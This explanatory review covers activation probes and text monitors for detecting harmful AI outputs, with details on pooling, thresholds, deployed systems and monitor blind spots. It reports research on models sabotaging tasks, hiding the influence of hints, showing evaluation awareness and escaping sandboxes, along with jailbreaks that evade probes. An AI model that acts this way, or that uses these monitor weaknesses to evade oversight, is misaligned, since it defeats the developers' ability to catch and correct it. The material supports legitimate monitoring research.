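The last token and the mean both miss the passage. The maximum catches it, but also raises an alarm over the single high score, which could come from a harmless use of one alarming word. For example, McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and changed its classification when they removed the word "emergency".

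In practice, each rule would have its own threshold. With a lower threshold, the mean rule would flag the passage in the example, but it would also flag more harmless responses.

Softmax pooling is a compromise between the mean and the maximum. It weights each token by exp(s_t/φ), so high-scoring tokens count for more, and φ determines how much more. With φ = 1, the harmful passage scores 3.46, which is close to the maximum. With φ = 5, the value McKenzie and colleagues used, the passage scores 0.95.

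The best rule depends on where in the text the evidence is. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, attention, softmax and mean pooling did best overall, and the last token consistently did badly. They think this is because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. The last token is a better choice for data like Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy replies, which differ mostly in the final word.

### Scoring a response while the model writes it

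A monitor that has to interrupt a response needs a score before the response is finished. In the example, the maximum would raise its alarm at token 5, and the rolling mean and moving average at token 6. The moving average is convenient because it needs only one stored number. Kramár and colleagues show that attention pooling can also run cheaply:

```
Z_(n+1) = Z_n + exp(q · h_(n+1))
A_(n+1) = A_n + (exp(q · h_(n+1)) / Z_(n+1)) · (s_(n+1) − A_n)
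```

A_n is the pooled score after n tokens, and Z_n is the sum of the unnormalised weights. The monitor can discard each activation after using it, so its memory use doesn't grow with the length of the response.

Training a probe for this purpose has a complication. The label applies to the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. If two training exchanges start with the same words and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probability for the shared opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by averaging the scores over 16 tokens to get s̄_t and weighting the loss at each position:

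```
loss = Σ_t w_t · (log loss at position t)
w_t = exp(s̄_t / τ) / Σ_j exp(s̄_j / τ)
```

The log loss is the one used in logistic regression, and τ is set to 1. Positions with a low score have almost no weight, so the probe can score the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as harmless without a penalty. A high score in a harmless exchange has a large weight, which is appropriate because one false alarm would interrupt the response. Averaging and weighting each improved the probe, and the two together worked best. In use, a moving average replaces the 16-token average.

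### Why long inputs are difficult

Adding 90 harmless tokens, each scoring −2, to the end of the first example lowers the mean from −0.1 to −1.81 and the attention score from 2.69 to 0.47. The attention score falls because the new tokens together receive nearly half the weight, even though each has only 1/31 the weight of a harmful one. The scores from the three rules that take a maximum don't change.

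Kramár and colleagues found this problem on a much larger scale when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes only on short inputs, then tested them on inputs of up to a million tokens. The long attacks consisted of a harmful request at the start or end of a large body of code, or just before its final part. The long harmless inputs contained ordinary coding requests instead.

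| Monitor | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless inputs | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

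Taking a maximum solves one problem but makes false alarms more likely on longer inputs, which have more chances to produce a high score by accident. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, 59% of harmless 900,000-token inputs would trigger an alarm. One of the team's probes, which added up the maximum scores from 20 directions, caught all the long attacks but raised false alarms on 82% of the long harmless inputs.

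As a compromise, the rolling attention probe takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest one. Harmless text elsewhere can't dilute a harmful passage, and one high-scoring token doesn't necessarily raise a window's average much. Training an attention probe on long inputs worked slightly better, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search about 2,500 probe designs. The best design performed about as well as the rolling attention probe and, like it, took maximums over tokens.

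### Calibration and thresholds

A pooled score is not a probability. One common way to convert it is to fit two numbers, a and c, on labelled examples that weren't used in training:

```
p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a S + c)))
```

The monitor is calibrated if, among responses with p near 80%, about 80% are bad. When a is positive, calibration keeps the responses in the same order, so it doesn't change the AUROC. But calibration matters if someone reads the output as a probability or combines it with another monitor's. McKenzie and colleagues' probes mostly underestimated how often conversations were high-stakes, and the errors were especially large on posts about mental health.

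Calibration also depends on how common bad cases are. Half the examples in McKenzie and colleagues' test sets were high-stakes. Suppose a monitor calibrated on such data gives a response a 90% probability of being bad, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only one response in 10,000 is bad, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999 instead of 1 to 1, and the corrected odds are 9 to 9,999. The probability that the response is bad is then about 0.09%.

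One way to set the threshold is to choose a tolerable false-positive rate. For a rate of 1%, the threshold is the score that 1% of harmless validation examples exceed. Kramár and colleagues instead minimise a weighted average of several error rates:

```
τ* = the τ that minimises  Σ_i w_i error_i(τ) / Σ_i w_i
```

The weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions. The monitor should almost never flag ordinary users, but it may occasionally flag someone asking about a famous data breach.

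These weights are policy judgements, and they have large effects. The team first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, found that the monitors missed too many, and raised it to 5. With the higher weight, the rolling attention probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns, down from 39%, but its false alarm rate on long harmless inputs rose from 0.4% to 1.2%.

### Base rates and a second check

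Suppose a model writes a million responses, of which 100 are bad, and a monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The monitor raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones (1% of the 999,900 harmless responses), so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct.

For half the alarms to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.009%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.009% would take about 33,000 harmless test cases, even if none of them triggered an alarm.

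Real probes often do worse than the one in this example. McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe had an average AUROC above 91%, but it caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-positive rate. The best language model they tested as a text monitor caught 55%.

A second check that uses more compute can examine only the responses the first monitor flags. Suppose it confirms 90% of the bad ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones.

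| | Bad responses | Harmless responses | Share of flagged responses that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All responses | 100 | 999,900 | – |
| Flagged by the probe | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Confirmed by the second check | 81 | about 100 | 45% |

The second check reads about 1% of the traffic and removes 99% of the false alarms, but it adds nine missed responses. These figures assume that the second check is no more likely to be wrong about the harmless responses the probe flagged than about other harmless responses. In practice, both may misclassify the same responses. If the second check wrongly confirmed 10% of the flagged harmless responses, about 1,000 false alarms would remain, and only 7.5% of the alarms would be correct.

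With a second check in place, the first threshold can be lower. If lowering it let the probe catch 99% of bad responses with a 5% false-positive rate, the same second check would flag 89 bad responses and about 500 harmless ones. This catches eight more bad responses than before, but the second check has to process five times as many responses.

### The probes for Gemini and Claude

Kramár and colleagues combine their probe with a language model by using two thresholds:

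```
S ≤ τ₁          no alarm
τ₁ < S < τ₂     the language model decides
S ≥ τ₂          alarm
```

They tested this on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the same model serving as the second check. The combination had a lower weighted error than either the probe or the language model alone, but the error bars overlap, so the ranking is uncertain. It cost about a fiftieth as much as using the language model alone. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to the second check as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

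These monitors are not robust to determined attackers. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests as parts of a story, the rolling attention probe missed 42% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% when it read the text. The tests covered only users' messages, not the model's replies. Google has since deployed probes informed by these findings in Gemini, but the paper doesn't give their error rates.

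Anthropic's system reads the exchange as Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its reply. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

```
S_final = 0.55 S_probe + 0.45 S_classifier
```

The probe's score therefore still affects the final score after the classifier has read the text. For example, a probe score of 3 and a classifier score of −2 give a final score of 0.75. Cunningham and colleagues keep the probe's score because the probe's and classifier's errors overlap less than those of two text classifiers. This is some evidence that the activations make different information available, though the smaller overlap could also come from the probe's much simpler design.

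They ran the system on real traffic for a month from December 2025 as a shadow deployment, so its decisions didn't affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. That is about 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals per million queries. The paper doesn't report how many of the refusals were correct. If one query in 10,000 were harmful, as in the earlier example, at least 400 of the 500 would be mistakes.

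To test robustness, people spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to find a jailbreak that worked on eight questions about weapons. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one attack that got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, and none that got answers to all eight. The system had the lowest vulnerability rate of the four in the paper, although the attackers spent different amounts of effort on each.

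Both systems look for misuse, which is easier to detect than a model's own intentions. The evidence of misuse is usually in the exchange, so experts can read an example and label it, and red-teamers can produce thousands more. A model that intends to deceive its user may write nothing that reveals it, so researchers have to get examples from models they have instructed or trained to deceive. Those models may differ from ones that deceive unprompted. A refusal rate of 0.05% on weapons questions is therefore weak evidence of how well a probe for deception would work.

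### Running costs

Probes add little computation because they reuse activations the model has already produced. McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate text monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion, roughly a million times as many, and one with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion.

Reading every layer takes more computation, but not enough to matter. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B needs 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion to run the 4-billion-parameter version. They appear to have used the wrong dimensions for the larger model. With the 62 layers and 5,376 numbers per activation that McKenzie and colleagues list, the probe needs about 667,000 operations, which is still only 1/12,000 of what the small model needs.

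Almost all of a staged system's compute thus goes to its second check. Anthropic's production system uses about one-fortieth of the compute of an earlier design in which a classifier read every exchange. Part of this saving comes from making the classifier more efficient, which alone cut compute by a factor of three.

In 2025, Anthropic found that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. Retraining the model's final layer as a detector worked better, matching or beating classifiers a quarter of the model's size. McKenzie and colleagues' probes were comparable to text monitors with roughly 8 to 12 billion parameters, but the strongest text monitor outperformed them. A probe takes so little compute that a developer could still run one on every token and use the compute saved for a stronger second check.

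The savings also depend on access to the activations. A company can't run a probe on another developer's model if the interface returns only text. It would have to process the text with an open model and read that model's activations, which takes as much compute as running a text monitor of the same size.

### What an alarm can trigger

What happens after an alarm should depend on how often the alarm is right. With the probe in the base-rate example, blocking every flagged response would stop 111 harmless responses for each bad one. Sending flagged responses to a second monitor delays the user briefly at most, so it is reasonable even with an inaccurate probe. Human review is practical only with far fewer false alarms, since reviewing 10,000 alarms at five minutes each would take over 800 hours.

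OpenAI added activation classifiers for sensitive subjects to Sol and Terra, two versions of its GPT-5.6 model. These probes can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. According to NeuralTrust, a security company, the text the user sees pauses while a separate check determines whether to block the answer or resume it. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, users can easily retry a blocked request on a less capable model, which makes a false alarm less disruptive. OpenAI also looks for patterns across conversations, so several weak alarms might justify action when one would not.

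For an AI agent, an alarm could instead hold an action for approval. The monitor would have to finish before the action takes effect, because stopping the text afterwards doesn't restore a deleted file or reverse a payment. It could therefore use a score pooled over the agent's reasoning before the action, but not one computed only at the end of the whole task.

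## Activation readings against written reasoning as predictors of behaviour

When an agent writes out its reasoning before it acts, a language model can check that text without access to the agent's activations. Adding a probe is worthwhile only if it detects problems that this text monitor would miss, or detects problems sooner or with less compute. The number of problems the text monitor misses depends partly on how often models leave the causes of their behaviour out of their written reasoning.

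### What models leave out

In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Richard Young gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. In 10,506 of about 35,000 responses, the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young then searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

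| Hint mentioned in the reasoning | Hint mentioned in the answer | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 48 | 0.5% |
| No | No | 1,236 | 11.8% |

A monitor that read only the answers would find no mention of the hint in 67% of these responses. Reading the reasoning as well would reduce that to 11.8%. So a developer can find most of the mentions missing from the answers by letting the text monitor read the reasoning, without using activation readings.

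The share of responses that mentioned the hint only in the reasoning varied widely by model, from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning traces but in none of its 819 answers. The kind of hint also mattered. Only 2.4% of responses failed to mention the hint anywhere when it was a professor's opinion, compared with about 17% when it was improperly obtained information.

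The figure of 11.8% is a rough estimate. Keyword matching misses paraphrases, but it also counts a mention as an acknowledgement even if the model writes that it will ignore the hint, and some of the keywords, such as "pattern" and "source", are common in ordinary reasoning. In a companion study, Young had a language model judge the full reasoning instead. It rated 53.9% of the reasoning about professors' opinions as faithful, while the keyword method found a mention of the hint in nearly 98% of those responses. The experiment also didn't require the hint to have changed the answer, so some of the models would have chosen the same wrong answer without it.

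Less public data is available for the most capable models, and it concerns actions rather than exam answers. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview by having it continue a task in which it had already begun to undermine a piece of research. *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, a post on the discussion site GreaterWrong, reports that the later of two versions actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *claude mythos system card*, a post on the personal blog monkfrom.earth, reports that the reasoning didn't match the behaviour in 65% of Mythos Preview's continuations, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6. If the 65% applies to the later version, that version continued the sabotage with mismatched reasoning in about 4.6% of all cases, roughly 30 times the rate for Opus 4.6.

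A monitor that reads both the reasoning and the action might still detect such a mismatch. Reasoning that the model never writes down is harder to detect. The blog quotes Anthropic's warning that Mythos Preview can do substantially more reasoning in a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token, which makes unwritten strategic thinking more plausible. In the system card (a safety report published with a model) for the later Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded, which the model doesn't always put into words.

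Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, more often expresses suspicion that it is being tested than any other recent Claude model except its twin, Fable 5.2. The model may be suspicious more often, or it may write its suspicions down more often, and we can't tell which by counting the written suspicions.

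### Where an activation monitor's advantage comes from

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* gives a precise account of what a text monitor can gain from reading the reasoning. Let X be the prompt, Z the written reasoning, O the output, and Y the property of the output that we want to predict, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The uplift δ is the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads X and Z, minus the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads only X. The paper proves that

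```
0 ≤ δ ≤ √( 2 I(Y; Z | X) )
```

Here I(Y; Z | X) is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning reduces our uncertainty about Y when we already know the prompt.

Suppose a model cheats half the time on a prompt, so a monitor that reads only the prompt is right 50% of the time. If the reasoning contains a clue that points to the correct outcome 60% of the time, the best monitor that also reads the reasoning is right 60% of the time, and δ is 10 percentage points. The mutual information is 0.020 nats (units based on the natural logarithm), so the bound on δ is √0.040, or 20 points.

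Reasoning may strongly affect the output and still be useless to the monitor:

```
I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)
```

The reasoning might determine which algorithm a program uses but contain no information about whether it cheats. The left-hand side would then be positive, but the first term on the right would be zero. Uplift is therefore possible but not guaranteed when a model needs written reasoning to do a task. This qualifies a hopeful argument about monitoring, that such a model will reveal its intentions in its reasoning.

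The same framework extends naturally to activations. If A stands for the activations that a model computes as it processes X and Z, then the weights and the text determine A completely, so

```
I(Y; A | X, Z) = 0
```

An ideal reader would learn nothing new from them, so any advantage of a real activation monitor must come from avoiding mistakes that real text monitors make. The paper divides these mistakes into two kinds and bounds the accuracy that they cost:

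```
accuracy lost ≤ √( 2 (information gap + elicitation error) )
```

The information gap is the difference between the outputs the monitor predicts after reading the reasoning and the outputs the model tends to produce. Elicitation error is the monitor's failure to recognise the property it is checking for, even in an output it has correctly predicted. This can happen, for example, when the rule for what counts as harmful is ambiguous, or when the monitor accepts a misleading justification or follows an instruction hidden in the text.

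A probe can have two advantages over an untrained text monitor in predicting whether a model will write something harmful. The model's activations already contain much of the computation that determines what it will write next, so the probe doesn't have to simulate the model. The probe also learns from its training examples what the person labelling them counts as harmful. A text classifier trained on the same examples would share the second advantage, so if a probe beats an untrained text monitor, we can't tell how much of its lead comes from the activations and how much from the labels.

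According to the paper, elicitation error is probably the larger problem with current models, because they have little ability to hide messages in their reasoning. If so, better text monitors would remove much of a probe's advantage.

A developer can also eliminate the information gap without activations by using the model as its own monitor. The developer would give the model the same prompt and reasoning, sample several responses, and classify each one. If three of ten were harmful, the estimated risk would be 30%. This takes far more computation than a probe, but it would be a hard baseline for a probe to beat.

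### Probes and judges on seven reasoning models

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed direct comparison in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*. They gave potentially harmful prompts to seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families. Each model wrote its reasoning and then a response, and a separate classifier, WildGuard, labelled the response as harmful or safe. The monitors had to predict this label before the response began.

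The text monitors were three language models that each read the reasoning and answered "safe" or "harmful". The probes read activations from 12 or 14 layers of each model, taking every second layer and leaving out the early ones. At each layer, a small neural network processes every token and keeps the highest value of each output across tokens. A final step then combines the layers. These probes have 46 to 86 million parameters, which makes them much larger than the linear probes in most other studies.

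There were several ways to train a probe. The one that took the least work used texts that already had labels, inserted into a fixed template that ended "The above content is". The one that took the most work used the model's own reasoning, labelled according to the response that followed. The table gives the average and range of AUROC across the seven models.

| Monitor | Average AUROC | Range |
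|---|---|---|
| Judge: Qwen3-8B | 76.6% | 66.0–81.4% |
| Judge: DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.6% | 68.5–87.8% |
| Judge: Qwen3-Next-80B | 82.2% | 75.0–86.3% |
| Last-token probe, template data | 70.5% | 53.0–85.6% |
| Last-token probe, model's own reasoning | 85.5% | 71.2–93.4% |
| Max-pooled probe, template data | 92.1% | 81.7–96.6% |
| Max-pooled probe, model's own reasoning | 96.0% | 93.4–97.2% |

The pooled probes score 10 to 14 points higher than the best judge on average, but the comparison favours the probes in several ways, so the gap is weaker evidence for activations than it looks.

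The judges read only the reasoning, while the probe scores also covered the user's prompt. This put the judges at a serious disadvantage, because a blatantly harmful request is much more likely to get a harmful response than a borderline one. In another of the paper's experiments, a classifier that used the probe's scores on the prompt and only the first 5% of the reasoning had an average AUROC of 90.6%, compared with 94.4% when it used all of the reasoning. Half of the reasoning texts were under 600 tokens long, so 5% is typically about 30 tokens, or a sentence or two. Most of the information the classifier needed was therefore available by then, and much of it probably came from the prompt. A judge that could read the prompt might have done a good deal better.

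The judges also had no training for the task. Their instructions defined harm with a short list of topics, which may not match WildGuard's definition, and they had to answer in one word without reasoning first. In the information-theoretic account, these all add elicitation error. In one case, the judge and the monitored model were both Qwen3-8B. The judge's AUROC was 81.1%, close to its 79.9% and 79.5% on the 4-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions. But this doesn't test how well the model can monitor itself, because the judge didn't have the prompt and didn't sample any responses.

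The comparison does show that a developer with labelled data can train a probe that is better than a quickly prompted judge. The data doesn't have to be hard to produce. Chrabąszcz and colleagues describe template data as nearly as good for training as the model's own reasoning. This is true of the Llama and Qwen models, where the max-pooled probe lost about one point on average when trained on template data. On the two Gemma models, however, it lost 10 and 12 points.

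The study also compares reading one token with pooling over all of them. Across all the kinds of training data, last-token probes averaged 72.0%, average-pooled probes 91.3% and max-pooled probes 92.5%. The last-token and average-pooled probes are the same type of classifier, so the 19-point difference between them must come from pooling. The max-pooled probe is a different type, so its lead is harder to interpret. Last-token scores also changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a monitor could give the opposite result if it read the wrong token.

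However, the 72.0% average understates how well last-token readings can work. The probe was trained on the last token of a fixed template, which is quite different from the last token of the model's reasoning. When trained on the model's own reasoning, the last-token probe averaged 85.5%, higher than any of the judges.

### Using the whole trajectory

A probe that runs after every token gives a series of scores, which Chrabąszcz and colleagues call a trajectory. Suppose the scores at five points in the reasoning are 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 for one response, and 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 for another. A static probe, which uses only the final pooled score, gives both responses 0.5. But the first response's score has fallen from its peak, so the ratio of its last score to its highest is 0.56, while the second's is still rising and has a ratio of 1.

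The researchers calculated 55 such features, including averages, slopes, the number of peaks, and the change where the prompt ends and the reasoning begins. They then trained a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, to predict harmful responses from these features. They tried every combination of seven models, four training datasets and four test datasets, 112 in all.

| Static probe's AUROC | Combinations | Average gain from the trajectory | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
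|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 34 | +21.7 points | 30 | 0 |
| 70–80% | 29 | +6.8 points | 22 | 0 |
| 80% or above | 49 | 0.0 points | 17 | 14 |

Using the trajectory helped when the static probe was weak, usually because the test data differed from the training data. Static probes trained on WildGuardMix averaged 92% on that dataset but 66% on Aegis, another collection of harmful and harmless conversations. For one Gemma model, the Aegis figure was 31%, meaning the probe usually scored safe responses above harmful ones. A trajectory classifier trained on WildGuardMix raised the average on Aegis to 82%, and one trained on Aegis itself reached 90%.

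Some of this gain may come from the trajectory classifier's extra training data rather than the shape of the trajectory. The static probe was trained on template texts with labels from the original dataset, while the trajectory classifier was also trained on the model's own reasoning, labelled by how the model behaved. A fairer test would train the static probe on the same extra examples.

A developer needs labelled examples of new data to tell that a probe has fallen below 70% on it, and could use the same examples to retrain the probe. If the probe is still good, adding the trajectory is about as likely to make it significantly worse as significantly better.

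The drop on Aegis also matters for the comparison with text monitors. The judges had no training set, so a change of dataset should affect them less than the probes. But the paper reports judge results only for WildGuardMix and two sets of maths problems, so it doesn't compare the two methods on Aegis. A static probe with an average AUROC of 66% might well have done worse than the judges there.

### Harmful responses after safe-looking reasoning

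The most worrying cases for an overseer are those where the reasoning looks safe but the response is harmful. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found this mismatch in 3–12% of samples, depending on the model and dataset. They collected 508 of these cases and set each monitor's threshold to allow false alarms on 5% of safe responses. The static probe caught 38.4% and the trajectory classifier 42.1%, a difference that isn't statistically significant.

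At a 5% false-positive rate, random guessing would catch 5% of the cases, so the probes clearly did better than chance. But they missed about 300 of the 508 cases, and that false-positive rate is far too high for an alarm that interrupts users. If 1% of responses were of this kind and nearly all the rest were safe, about 12 of every 13 alarms would be false.

These figures also don't show that the probes detect more than a text monitor would, because the researchers didn't score the judges on the same 508 cases. Those cases would have been hard for the judges anyway, since they were selected because the reasoning looked safe to a text classifier. This excluded cases that are easy for text monitors, but not those that are easy for probes. To learn how much each monitor can add to the other, we would also need to know how many of the probes' misses a text monitor catches.

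The paper's examples suggest that some of the reasoning was less misleading than its label implies. In one, a user asks for simulated messages that encourage self-harm, supposedly for research. The model reasons that the messages should be realistic enough to be useful without being actually harmful, and then writes messages telling someone to end their life. WildGuard labelled the reasoning as safe, but a careful reader would surely have expected a harmful response. In the other, a model plans harmless ideas for a prank call and then suggests pretending to be a stranded hiker who needs help. That looks more like poor judgement than a hidden intention. The model need not have been concealing anything in either case, so a probe's success on them is little evidence that it would detect concealment.

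### Predictions made before the reasoning is finished

A probe may also give a warning sooner than the text does. As *Why Models Know But Don't Say* recounts, Boppana and colleagues (2026) used probes to show that models often settle on an answer early in their reasoning but keep writing as though they were still deciding. The probes could identify the final answer well before a monitor reading the text could, particularly on easy questions that mostly required recall. In related work, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning had less and less influence on the answer after about 70–85% of its length.

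An early reading is useful for stopping a response or saving computation. It is weaker evidence that the text leaves something out, because a monitor that reads the reasoning to the end may make the same prediction. A delay of a few hundred tokens may not matter if the alarm only has to come before the model acts.

Early predictions may also succeed because some questions are harder than others, and a monitor can often predict a wrong answer from the question alone. In maths experiments, Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a model's final answer would be wrong. Their trajectory classifiers had an average AUROC of 85.7% with the first 5% of the reasoning and 84.2% with all of it. Unlike the harmfulness results, these come from classifiers trained and tested on different parts of the same dataset. The rest of the reasoning did not raise the average AUROC, so the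 classifiers may simply be recognising difficult questions. Testing a monitor that reads only the question would show how much of the score this explains.

The length of the reasoning might also affect the result. When the researchers used the first 50 tokens instead of the first 5%, AUROC fell to 77.7%, although 5% of a typical text is only about 40 tokens. They conclude that the relevant information is in the longer texts. But 5% of a longer text contains more tokens, so the number of tokens could reveal how long the whole reasoning will be, and models may write more on questions they get wrong. The researchers removed the token count from the features, and they point out that the static probe also did worse with a fixed number of tokens. Some of the remaining features, such as the number of peaks, still depend on length. A monitor running on a live model also couldn't use a 5% cutoff,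 because the total length isn't known until the reasoning ends.

Neither kind of monitor was good at judging maths answers on unfamiliar data. Static probes trained on another maths dataset scored 66–76% on competition problems and 31–76% on primary-school word problems. The Qwen3-8B judge, tested on four of the models, was right 52–58% of the time with correct and incorrect answers weighted equally; guessing would give 50%. The judge saw the model's reasoning but not the question, which makes misreadings of the question harder to notice.

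### Giving both monitors the same training

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, made a fairer comparison by training a text classifier and a probe on the same labels. The task was to detect whether a model had relied on a hint in the user's message, such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think". The researchers ran the model with and without the hint and counted a response as reliant only if the hint had changed the answer to the one it suggested. This definition is stricter than Young's, which counts every response that matches a misleading hint.

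Unusually, the hints in this study were correct, so an answer that matched the hint could mean either that the model relied on it or that the model solved the problem itself. To tell which, the monitor has to infer what the model would have answered without the hint. With an incorrect hint, a matching answer would usually be enough to identify reliance, because the model would rarely have made the same mistake unprompted.

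The study used several versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model. One wrote out its reasoning, and two others used latent reasoning, in which the model feeds its final-layer activation back in as the next input instead of writing a token. Latent reasoning takes fewer steps but leaves no text for a monitor to read. The researchers trained all the versions to use hints. Afterwards, the version with written reasoning answered 59.5% of the maths problems correctly without a hint and 98.6% with one, so it needed the hint for roughly 39% of them.

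Ferreira and colleagues compared four monitors:

- a simple rule that flags every answer matching the hint
- Qwen3-14B, prompted to judge whether the written reasoning reflects reliance on the hint
- a language model fine-tuned to classify the text
- a probe on the activations at the answer tokens

The probe performed well most consistently across tasks and kinds of reasoning, but monitors that read the written reasoning could match it on maths problems. This is because the text can show that an answer didn't come from the calculation, as when the calculation ends in 50 but the model gives the hinted answer of 60. The text monitors did worse than the probe on common-sense questions, where many different arguments can support the same answer, so a model can write a plausible case for the hinted one.

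The researchers also translated the latent models' internal states into text, using a logit lens or a trained decoder. A classifier fine-tuned on these translations matched the probe on maths problems but not on common-sense questions. When the researchers changed the test dataset, the monitors kept most of their performance in maths but lost more on common-sense questions.

This is better evidence for activations than a comparison with an untrained judge, because the text classifier was trained on the same labels as the probe. The study also plausibly suggests that a probe should help when the reasoning could have led to the same answer whether or not the model used the hint. But the models had only a billion parameters, wrote very short reasoning, and had been deliberately trained to follow hints. The probe also read the activations at the answer itself, so it explained an answer the model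 had already given rather than predicting one.

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, had several kinds of monitor predict from a model's reasoning whether its final response would be safe. A linear probe on the activations did better than all the text monitors, which included capable language models, fine-tuned classifiers and human readers. Much of its lead came from cases in which the reasoning contradicted the response that followed. Some of the text monitors were also trained, so training on labelled examples alone is unlikely to explain the probe's lead. The result supports the view that activations can provide information that is hard to extract from the text, at least for responses to harmful requests.

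### Where text monitors do better

In several of the comparisons described earlier, however, methods that used text did better than methods that used activations. The strongest text monitor beat McKenzie and colleagues' probes on high-stakes conversations, Gemini 2.5 Flash beat Kramár and colleagues' rolling attention probe on harmful requests disguised as stories, and Claude Opus 4.8 got more information from texts than Qwen3-8B did from descriptions of its own activations.

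In these cases the evidence was in the text, and the text monitor was a capable model with broad knowledge of the world. It can recognise a disguised request that resembles nothing in a probe's training data, and it can explain its decision to a human reviewer. It can also apply a new rule from a written description, whereas a probe needs new examples. A probe needs little compute, runs quickly, and can use conclusions that are present in the model's activations but not in its text. The comparison depends heavily on the size of the text monitor, so a probe may outperform an 8-billion-parameter judge but do worse than the best model available.

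These advantages differ enough that using both monitors is an obvious idea. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025) compares a monitor given only a model's text with one also given a deception probe's score for each token. The second monitor did better, but only slightly. This comparison is more useful than testing a probe against a judge, because a developer can use both.

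Combining two monitors can appear to improve detection when it only produces more alarms. Suppose a text monitor catches 60% of bad cases, a probe catches 40%, and each has a 1% false-positive rate. If their errors are independent, a system that raises an alarm whenever either monitor does will catch 76% of bad cases, with a false-positive rate of about 2%. But the text monitor alone might catch 70% if its threshold were lowered until it also had a 2% false-positive rate. The probe would then have added 6 percentage points rather than 16. If the probe caught only cases that the text monitor also caught, it would add false alarms without catching any more bad cases.

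The gain therefore depends on whether the monitors make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues' probe and text classifier share relatively few errors, which is encouraging, but their system detects misuse, and the overlap may be larger for deception or sabotage by the model itself.

### Answers and actions

Nearly all of these comparisons test predictions about an answer, such as whether it is harmful, correct or influenced by a hint. A developer can block harmful answers without predicting them, simply by classifying each answer before the user sees it. In many of these settings, a probe's forecast saves some time and computation but isn't the only chance to prevent harm.

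Some harmful actions look ordinary. A command that opens a file of credentials may be a normal part of the job or a deliberate attempt to get around a restriction. To distinguish the two, a monitor may need information about what the model understood about the restriction. If the written reasoning doesn't mention the restriction, a reading from the activations could be valuable. A direct comparison between a probe and a strong text monitor that is given the instructions, the reasoning and the proposed action would be most useful in these cases.

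Anthropic has run tests that could provide data for this comparison. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic put its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. Each scenario has a clear outcome that doesn't require another model to judge a text, so researchers could check whether a probe predicted an escape before it happened.

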